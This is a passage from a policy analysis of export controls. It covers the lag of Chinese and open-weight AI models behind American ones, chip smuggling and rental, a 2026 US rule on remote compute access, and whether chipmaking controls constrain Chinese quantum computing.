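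*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that the gap on private benchmarks is nearly twice the gap on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, knowingly or not. Poor hosting may also explain part of the difference, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and some hosts run them badly.

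In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute compared two Chinese models with older American ones on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to attack step by step. It found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute warned that this result did not carry over to other skills, and it could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that two American models had made in April 2026.

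In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with American models. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. K3 was clearly better than earlier Chinese models but still far behind the newest American ones.

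| Measured by | What it compares | Period | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models with the best models | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models with the best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with American ones | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | April 2026 | 8 months |
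| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese models, cyber only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, cyber only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Press reports in the summer gave a very different impression. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, or building what users see on a website. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, noted that K3 came out only 7 days after OpenAI's model and 37 days after Anthropic's, but went on to question the comparison. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap in test scores at 6% in June, compared with 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in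 the state-run China Daily, put it at 3% in October.

Percentages like these depend heavily on the tests. In late November the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That is a gap of 28%. The index had just added harder tests, including one for how often models make things up, and American developers had released stronger models. When most models get nearly full marks on a test, the gap between them looks small even if one is much better at difficult work.

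Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models lagging, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up. The evaluations are more reliable than the commentary, especially those that include private tests.

### Open-weight models and Chinese models

How far open-weight models trail the frontier is an imperfect measure of how far China trails the United States. Some open-weight models are American, such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and some Chinese developers keep their best models closed. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 was among the leading open-weight models, so the open-weight lag was partly a gap between American firms. This probably helps explain why Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag is three months, while its estimate of the national lag is seven.

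By 2026 the difference was much smaller, because the best open-weight models were Chinese. Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, one of the strongest Chinese models without open weights.

Both measures leave out unreleased models. American developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so the true gap may be larger.

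### Signs of scarcity in China

Training a single good model takes fewer chips than the American lead suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, is 11 times as high, yet the two models' scores are only 2 points apart. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, with H100s at 35% utilisation, K2.5's final run would need about 2,100 chips for 90 days, which a Chinese start-up can obtain.

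The difference is much larger in total budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The report also cites Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Company heads usually play down such a gap, which makes his remark more credible, although he may also want more chips from Beijing.

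The most direct sign of scarcity came in November 2026, when Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips abroad. This is one press report about one company, but it is what supporters of denial would expect.

The way developers divide work between chips also suggests a shortage of good ones. Leading Chinese labs such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more Chinese chips to serve users, according to The Straits Times. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this split mostly to software. The software for Chinese chips is unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, so training on them costs more. Developers accept that cost when they cannot get Western chips.

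Low prices for Chinese models do not rule out a chip shortage. UK AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A firm short of chips would normally charge more, but its price may be low only because the model needs little compute per token. A low price also does not show how many customers the developer could serve.

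The newest Chinese models also have less of a price advantage. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing firm Vals AI had seven models build the same online coffee shop. Most produced a fully working site. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99 and Kimi K3 cost $11.91, but OpenAI's budget model cost only $4.35, about the same as Alibaba's model at $4.08.

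Open weights make it harder to tell how much the chip shortage limits Chinese developers' ability to serve customers. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase run Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero, so they don't use the developers' chips or have to pay the developers. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. A lack of chips to serve customers could explain some of that gap, but so could releasing models for free.

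### Licensed, smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have more compute than Chinese fabs supply, because they also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which complied with US limits when Nvidia introduced them. When the United States began requiring licences for the H20, Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars in inventory.

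The United States later licensed sales of the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. On paper, one H200 does as many operations a second as two of Huawei's 950DTs, and it runs Nvidia's software. Nvidia has since stopped those sales, but the chips Chinese firms already have remain useful for years.

The Straits Times says Nvidia's most advanced chips still reach China "in modest quantities", while the estimate by Nanos, Patel and Sherman implies that the number of smuggled accelerators is about two-thirds of the number Huawei will make in 2026. Both can be right if the larger figure includes older chips and several years of smuggling, in which case smuggled chips may still be a large part of what Chinese developers train on.

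Renting is simpler, because the chips never enter China. A developer in Beijing can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia and get back a trained model. Tom's Hardware calls such rentals an open secret. It also cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region have had spare capacity since the United States tightened its rules, which suggests that Chinese customers had been using much of it. Because rented chips are outside China, national shares such as Pilz and colleagues' 15% understate what Chinese developers can use.

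### What following the leaders is worth

Chinese developers also save compute by learning from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American labs closely. Developers can follow by distilling American models, copying methods that American labs have already proved, or buying similar training data at a lower price.

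Even a lag of 13 or 14 months is well short of the 21 months that a sixteenth of the compute would suggest. The difference may come from Chinese developers' own efficiency, the chips they rent, or errors in either estimate, since both are rough.

Epoch AI argues that such savings narrow the gap only if they give more help to the side with less computing power, and new algorithms usually don't. Copying the leader's methods helps followers, but even a lab that knew a method on the day of release would need about three months to train a new model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

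Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is the most likely source of a one-sided gain for Chinese developers. A developer can distil DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, but by less than the tenfold gap in spending. Smaller copies also lose ability. On a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model nearly as large scored 62.1%, and one a fifth of the size scored 49.1%.

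American developers can make distillation harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October and that developers now hide their models' reasoning. ChinaTalk says that if American labs held new models back for six months to test them, Chinese labs would lose about six months of models to learn from.

The shortage may also have changed what Chinese researchers work on. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models. They also counted forks, the copies that programmers make of open projects to change them. Around major US policy events, forks rose by 0.143 a week per Chinese language-model project and by 0.012 per American one. This association does not prove that the controls caused the shift. Chinese policy had favoured open software for years, and DeepSeek's success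 may have attracted programmers anyway.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States has now moved to restrict rented compute. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, due to take effect three days later, that controls who may use American chips in data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the National Law Review (2026). The rule also covers companies with a parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

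TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it about 16,000 TPP. The threshold therefore equals roughly 750 H100s. At 35% utilisation, that many H100s would need more than eight months for a training run like Kimi K2.5's and about eight years for one like GPT-5's. The threshold allows small experiments and serving some users, but hardly any training of leading models.

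The Bureau applies its limit to the combined total for data centres that share computing work. A Chinese firm could apparently still rent just under the limit at each of several separate sites. That would work poorly for training a large model, which needs its chips connected, but well enough for serving users.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre that starts renting enough of them to a Chinese company needs permission, and those already doing so must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or stop. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. The Bureau judges applications case by case. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems if the user notifies the Bureau.

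A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that they will be diverted to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. This part mainly targets smuggling, while the TPP threshold targets renting.

The rule's weak point is the word "knows", because a Chinese firm could rent through an intermediary that hides its owner. The rule treats a data centre's refusal to give information as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve, but this helps more with careless sellers than with dishonest ones.

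### Has denial failed, worked or not yet taken effect?

Critics who think denial has failed point to the short lag. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the open-models newsletter Interconnects, notes that American companies have far more resources but can't seem to pull away. If the critics are right, the lag should stay near six months or shrink in 2027, even after the rented chips are gone, because Chinese developers would find other ways to save compute. The narrowing on UK AISI's cyber tests supports their view.

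Their argument has a gap, however, because Chinese developers trained most of these models on American chips. The models show that controls on finished chips leaked, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of denying chipmaking equipment, since few of them depended on what SMIC and CXMT could make. A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be a fairer test.

Supporters of denial reply that it limits the quantity of AI China can have more than the quality of its best model. They argue that Chinese developers have enough chips for one strong training run, but not for as many experiments or users as their rivals. If so, these developers should do worse on unfamiliar tasks than on public tests, and delay releases whenever they lose chips. The private test results, Z.ai's delay and the spending gap fit this explanation, but low prices fit it less well. It is the best-supported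 explanation so far, although weak results on private tests could also come from distillation or from tuning models to public tests.

It may also be too early to judge the shortage's effect. Huawei probably still had TSMC dies and foreign memory in stock at the start of this year, and American developers are still building the data centres that would give them a much larger lead. If this explains why the lag is short, the lag should grow during 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years. It could widen even if the ratio of compute stays constant, because the leaders can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research.

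Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months. That estimate assumes that defences against distillation will hold Chinese developers back further, and one strong Chinese release could prove it wrong.

Supporters of denial could always say it is too early to judge the controls, so it helps to set a date. Most of the licences for rented chips should be settled by mid-February 2027. If the rule has closed the rental market and Chinese models released in 2028 are still only six or seven months behind on private tests, delayed effects will no longer be a good explanation for the small gap.

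## Whether chipmaking equipment also limits quantum computers

Chipmaking equipment has so far mattered much less for quantum computers than for AI. AI developers need millions of chips from the newest production lines, while quantum developers build few machines, most of which use chips with fairly coarse features. Quantum developers depend on other hard-to-get equipment, such as refrigerators that cool a chip to within a hundredth of a degree of absolute zero. Since 2024 the United States and its allies have restricted sales of these refrigerators to China as well.

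### Qubits and error correction

A quantum computer calculates with qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of both, and a group of qubits can share a state that can't be described one qubit at a time. Some algorithms use this to simulate molecules or break common kinds of encryption in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer needs. But heat, stray fields and flaws in the material easily disturb qubits. Good machines make an error about once in every few hundred to few thousand two-qubit operations, and useful algorithms need millions or billions of operations. Engineers therefore spread the information of one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical qubits, which they repeatedly check for errors.

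The best-studied way to do this, the surface code, uses a grid of 2d² − 1 physical qubits, where d is called the distance of the code. It helps only if physical operations fail less than about 1% of the time. Below that threshold, each increase of d by two divides the logical error rate by a roughly constant factor. In 2024, Google measured a factor of 2.14 on its Willow chip and a logical error rate of 0.143% per round of checks at distance 7. Reaching one error in a million rounds at the same factor would take ten more increases, to distance 27, or 1,457 physical qubits for each logical one. Slightly worse qubits that gave a factor of 1.4 from the same starting point would need distance 51 and 5,201 physical qubits for each logical one, about 3.6 times as many.

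### What each kind of qubit needs from a fab

Developers are pursuing several kinds of qubit, and none has clearly won. CNAS's *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026) notes that a technology central to one kind may be largely unnecessary for another.

| Kind of qubit | What holds the information | What it needs from a chip fab | Scarce inputs from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superconducting (Google, IBM) | A circuit of superconducting metal | Clean metal films and uniform junctions | Dilution refrigerators, helium-3, low-noise amplifiers |
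| Silicon spin (Intel, Diraq) | The spin of an electron in a transistor-like trap | Uniform gates tens of nanometres wide | The same refrigerators, enriched silicon |
| Photonic (PsiQuantum, Xanadu) | Light in a chip's channels | Smooth channels hundreds of nanometres wide | Low-loss optical materials, cooling for detectors |
| Trapped ion (Quantinuum, IonQ) | A charged atom above a chip | Electrodes micrometres wide | Lasers, vacuum systems |
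| Neutral atom (QuEra, Pasqal) | An atom in a focused laser beam | Almost nothing for the qubit itself | Lasers, precision optics |

A superconducting qubit is often a few tenths of a millimetre across, thousands of times wider than a transistor. Its most delicate part is the Josephson junction, two pieces of metal with an oxide layer about a nanometre thick between them. The current through the junction falls exponentially as the oxide gets thicker, so small variations in thickness change the frequency at which the qubit responds. Neighbouring qubits disturb each other if their frequencies clash. A fab that can repeat the same process on every part of a wafer helps prevent this, but a scanner that prints finer features does not.

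Laboratories usually make these junctions by evaporating metal through a mask from two angles and then lifting off the excess. *Path toward manufacturable superconducting qubits with relaxation times exceeding 0.1 ms* (Verjauw, 2022) reports that this technique is generally incompatible with modern mass production, so a developer that wants an industrial fab's process control has to change how it makes the qubit.

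Silicon spin qubits are the qubits most similar to ordinary chips. Metal gates trap a single electron in each qubit, and an operator tunes the trap with voltages. If the traps differ too much, each needs separate tuning and wiring, which becomes unmanageable with thousands of qubits. *A flexible 300 mm integrated Si MOS platform* (Li, Dumoulin Stuyck et al., 2021) describes a process at the research centre imec that makes features down to 30 nm with a spread of only about 1.6 nm. It combines ordinary lithography with an electron beam, which draws patterns directly. An electron beam is too slow for mass-producing phone chips but works for small numbers of qubits, so a laboratory can print fine gates without an EUV scanner. Intel used EUV for its 12-qubit Tunnel Falls chip in 2023, but it already had the machines.

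The silicon itself is harder to obtain. Almost 5% of the atoms in natural silicon are silicon-29, whose magnetic nuclei disturb the electron's spin, so developers want silicon enriched in silicon-28. CNAS says this enriched silicon often reaches the United States through foreign suppliers.

Photonic chips guide infrared light through channels that have to be a few hundred nanometres wide, so printing them narrower would be pointless. Rough channel edges scatter light, however, and when a photon is lost, so is the qubit it carries. A photon that passes through 20 components, each with a 1% chance of losing it, has an 18% chance of being lost.

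Quantum computers that use trapped ions or neutral atoms depend least on fabs. Atoms of the same isotope are identical, so developers of these computers don't have to worry about variation between qubits the way other developers do. Their difficulty is controlling the atoms with stable lasers in a good vacuum. CNAS finds that few firms supply suitable lasers, and that these firms design them for laboratories, not continuous operation.

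### Qubits from industrial fabs

Several developers have moved to 300 mm production lines, mainly because the machines there repeat each step precisely. The results are good, though most involve very few qubits.

Intel reported in 2024 that it had tested hundreds of spin-qubit devices across whole 300 mm wafers at 1.6 degrees above absolute zero. It used a cryogenic wafer prober, a machine that makes electrical contact with each device on a cold wafer. Before such machines, researchers had to cut out a few dies and cool them one batch at a time. Intel used the faster feedback to make its process more uniform and reported operations on single qubits that succeeded 99.9% of the time.

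*Industrial 300 mm wafer processed spin qubits in natural silicon/silicon-germanium* (2024) reports single-qubit operations more than 99% accurate on imec's line. The qubits kept their phase, the delicate part of a quantum state, for about 1 microsecond, or about 50 microseconds with a correcting pulse. In 2025 the Australian company Diraq and imec reported times of up to 30 microseconds without the pulse and 803 with it, for a two-qubit device in enriched silicon, which has had most of its silicon-29 removed. The two devices also differ in design, so enrichment may not explain the whole improvement. All of the Diraq device's operations were more than 99% accurate, and the team traced most of the remaining errors to leftover silicon-29 rather than to defects from the industrial process.

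That is the strongest evidence that a commercial-style fab can make good spin qubits. The device is still a long way from a useful computer, because it had two qubits and 99% fidelity is only at the edge of what the surface code tolerates. Researchers were still working on qubit quality in October 2026, when *Control-Noise Trade-offs in Industrially Integrated 28Si/SiGe Spin-1/2 Qubits* (2026) came out. The trade-off in its title is general, because a qubit that responds strongly to control signals usually responds strongly to electrical noise as well.

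PsiQuantum, a Californian company, makes photonic chips on 300 mm wafers at the American foundry GlobalFoundries. *Integrated Photonic Quantum Computing* (2026) gives its accuracy as 99.98% for preparing and measuring a qubit and 99.22% for a fusion, the operation that links two qubits. According to the company's own paper, *A manufacturable platform for photonic quantum computing* (Alexander, Bahgat and colleagues, 2024), these figures are based only on photons that the detectors caught. They overstate the accuracy because they leave out photon loss, the main obstacle to scaling up.

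Superconducting qubits are usually judged by how long they hold their energy. Qubits made with Verjauw's industry-compatible method held theirs for 70 microseconds on average. *CMOS-Compatible, Wafer-Scale Processed Superconducting Qubits Exceeding Energy Relaxation Times of 200µs* (Mayer, Weber and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of up to 100 microseconds for qubits made on 200 mm wafers, an older size, at a Fraunhofer institute in Munich.

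IBM announced in November 2025 that it was making its quantum processors on a 300 mm line in Albany, New York. It said this had at least halved the time needed to build each new processor and allowed chips ten times as complex. These are IBM's own claims, but they fit the purpose of using such a line, which is to learn faster. Quantum chips don't require such a line yet, and Google made its Willow quantum chip in its own small facility in Santa Barbara.

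### What governments withhold

In September 2024 the United States restricted exports of quantum computers and many of their parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) requires a licence for these items worldwide, with a presumption of approval for close allies and a presumption of denial for China and other countries of concern.

| Item | What the rule covers | Why it matters |
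| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum computers | 34 or more working, connected qubits, below a set error rate | Shows that a developer can build larger systems |
| Refrigerators | At least 600 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 degrees above absolute zero, for over 48 hours | Larger machines need more cooling |
| Cryogenic chips | Circuits that work at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero or colder | Can replace long cables to control equipment outside |
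| Amplifiers | Certain very low-noise types | Make a qubit's faint signal readable |
| Wafer probers | Certain cryogenic models | Speed up testing |
| Enriched silicon and germanium | Several chemical forms, above set purities | Remove magnetic nuclei near spin qubits |

The threshold of 34 qubits is low. The full state of 34 qubits can be represented by 2³⁴ numbers, or about 275 GB, which fits on one large server. The rule therefore applies to machines long before they can outperform ordinary computers. The permitted error rate rises with the number of qubits and levels off at 1% around 2,000 qubits. Nguyen (2025) argues that such thresholds reflect what governments imagine quantum computers will do more than what present machines can do. This criticism is fair for the limits on whole computers, which Chinese teams can build themselves, but weaker for the limits on parts.

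The refrigerators use a mixture of helium-3 and ordinary helium-4. At very low temperatures the mixture separates into two layers, and pumping helium-3 atoms from one layer into the other absorbs heat. Helium-3 comes mostly from the decay of tritium, which is used in nuclear weapons, so few countries can supply it. The Singapore research institute RSIS (2022) reported that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted supplies and delayed some quantum projects. Russia does not take part in the Western controls and could sell helium-3 to China.

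The Bureau makes an exception for Chinese and other restricted nationals working in the United States, who may use controlled quantum technology if their employers report it each year. Temporary residents earn more than half of the quantum-related degrees awarded by American universities, and the Bureau concluded that losing these workers would be "devastating" to progress. Chinese researchers who return home can therefore still take their knowledge with them.

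Allies adopted their controls at about the same time, avoiding a long delay like the one between American and Dutch controls on chipmaking tools. Nguyen lists virtually identical rules in countries including Britain, Canada, Germany, Italy, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) explains that governments acted individually because Russia had obstructed updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement since 2022. The EU's list followed on 15 November 2025 and covers both quantum technologies and chipmaking equipment, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. Finland's participation matters most because the Finnish company Bluefors is a leading maker of dilution refrigerators.

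Washington had earlier restricted particular Chinese buyers, putting eight quantum companies on the Entity List in November 2021, according to RSIS's *Will Quantum Supply Chains Fall Victim to Geopolitics*. The legal site Lawfare says the 2021 listings included the start-up QuantumCTek and a large research institute at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), the country's leading quantum university. More listings followed in 2024, along with a ban on most American investment in Chinese quantum firms.

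### China's processors

USTC builds the Zuchongzhi series of superconducting processors, the closest Chinese equivalents to Google's. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) describes the first Zuchongzhi processor in the table, and *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage* (2024) describes the second. The error rates are averages.

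| Processor | Year | Qubits | Single-qubit error | Two-qubit error | Readout error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Sycamore | 2019 | 53 | 0.16% | 0.62% | 3.8% |
| Zuchongzhi | 2021 | 66 | 0.14% | 0.59% | 4.5% |
| Google Willow | 2024 | 105 | 0.035% | 0.33% | 0.77% |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0 | 2024 | 105 | 0.10% | 0.38% | 0.82% |

USTC took two years to match Google's Sycamore. By the end of 2024 it had as many qubits as Google, with slightly more errors in two-qubit operations and about three times as many in single-qubit ones. The gap is larger in error correction. USTC reported in December 2025 that its newer Zuchongzhi 3.2 had passed the error-correction threshold, a year after Google published the same result. Its errors fell by a factor of only 1.4 with each increase in code distance, compared with 2.14 for Google.

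Qubit counts alone are a poor way to compare these machines. IBM built a chip with 1,121 qubits in 2023, but its later Heron chips have 156 better ones. In November 2025 IBM said that 57 of the 176 connections on its latest Heron made less than one error in 1,000 operations, a third of Willow's average rate. The best connections on any chip are better than its average, so this does not show that Heron is better than Willow overall.

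CNAS judges China to be near parity with the United States in quantum computing. Freymann, Orbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantum Revolution*, say the United States leads in computing platforms and China in deploying quantum communications. The error-correction results support a US lead in computing, but they suggest that China is one or two years behind, whereas SMIC's chips are about five years behind.

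Zuchongzhi 3.0 is weak evidence about the 2024 controls, because USTC published it only three months after the American rule and must have bought most of the equipment earlier. The 2021 listings are a better test. They did not stop progress, since USTC's researchers caught up on qubit count within three years, but European suppliers could still sell to Chinese laboratories for most of that time. Zuchongzhi 3.2 came out later, but it is also weak evidence, because a laboratory needs only a few refrigerators for one processor and USTC may already have owned them.

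### Chinese refrigerators and electronics

The controls seem to have disrupted Chinese laboratories but also helped Chinese suppliers win customers. In *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain*, a 2025 commentary for the London think tank RUSI, Elias Huber writes that Chinese suppliers had struggled to persuade laboratories to try unproven equipment. Once foreign firms could no longer sell freely, the laboratories had to help local suppliers succeed. Local firms also repair equipment on site, while a foreign machine might have to go back to Europe or the United States.

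Chinese fabs turned to local toolmakers for similar reasons, but Huber argues that substitution is easier for quantum computing because its supply chain is shallower. This is plausible for refrigerators, which are difficult to build but have far fewer parts than a lithography scanner. Buyers can also check the most important specification by measuring how cold the refrigerators get and how much heat they remove.

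In early 2025 China's industry ministry also published 17 quantum challenges with defined targets, including for refrigerators and control electronics, and offered funding to teams that took them on, according to *China's Quantum Flywheel* (Huber, 2026). Huber reports that Chinese firms now claim to have refrigerators better than foreign ones and silicon pure enough for spin qubits. The claims come from product launches, and nobody has published independent long-term tests of the machines. He also counts more than 40 investment rounds in Chinese quantum companies in the first half of 2026.

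It is uncertain how much of this the controls caused. CSIS's *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement* points to more than 20 years of steady government investment in basic science, which began long before any quantum controls. The controls probably had more effect on which refrigerators laboratories bought than on Beijing's plans.

The United States also depends on Chinese suppliers. CNAS says it gets most of its thin-film lithium niobate, a material for photonic chips, from China. According to RUSI, the Chinese firm Precilaser has sold Harvard nearly 100 sets of laser equipment. Freymann and colleagues conclude that no country is self-sufficient in quantum technology, so a government that cuts off a rival's parts has to consider which of its own parts come from that rival.

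### How far the bottleneck argument holds

By a rough calculation, fab capacity matters much less for quantum computers than for AI. A machine with 1,000 logical qubits, at 1,457 physical qubits each, would need about 1.5 million physical qubits. If each took up one square millimetre, roughly the spacing on today's superconducting chips, they would fill 21 wafers of 300 mm. Huawei needs about 123,000 wafers for the AI dies it wants in 2026. Developers would use many more wafers in testing and failed attempts, but even 21,000 would be a small fraction of one large fab's yearly output.

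Scanner time and the number of wafers a country can process are therefore unlikely to limit quantum computing. China already has 300 mm lines at 28 nm and coarser, which can print small enough features for most superconducting and photonic chips. But a fab would have to adapt its process for a customer with tiny orders, and a foundry busy with phone or AI chips has little reason to do so.

Cryogenic control chips do need a more modern process, though not the newest one. Today's laboratories run cables from each qubit to electronics outside the refrigerator, and 1.5 million qubits would need far more cables than any refrigerator could cool, so engineers want to put the electronics inside. *Spin Readout in a 22 nm Node Integrated Circuit* (2025) describes a step toward this with a chip from a 22 nm process, a generation of chips that Chinese fabs can already make.

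Error rates, cooling and a lack of skilled people limit quantum computers more today than chipmaking equipment does. The Bureau's rule cites a global shortage of quantum expertise and describes it as one of the largest obstacles to faster progress. According to CNAS, less than 12% of US federal quantum funding since 2018 has gone to enabling technologies and manufacturing infrastructure.

Whether this changes depends on which kind of qubit succeeds. If silicon spin qubits succeed, developers will need dense, very uniform gates. Export controls on advanced patterning, inspection tools and cold wafer probers could then hold China back much as they do in logic chips. If neutral atoms succeed, lasers and optics will matter far more than lithography scanners. Huber reports a boom in neutral-atom start-ups in China, where the number of quantum hardware companies is approaching 30.
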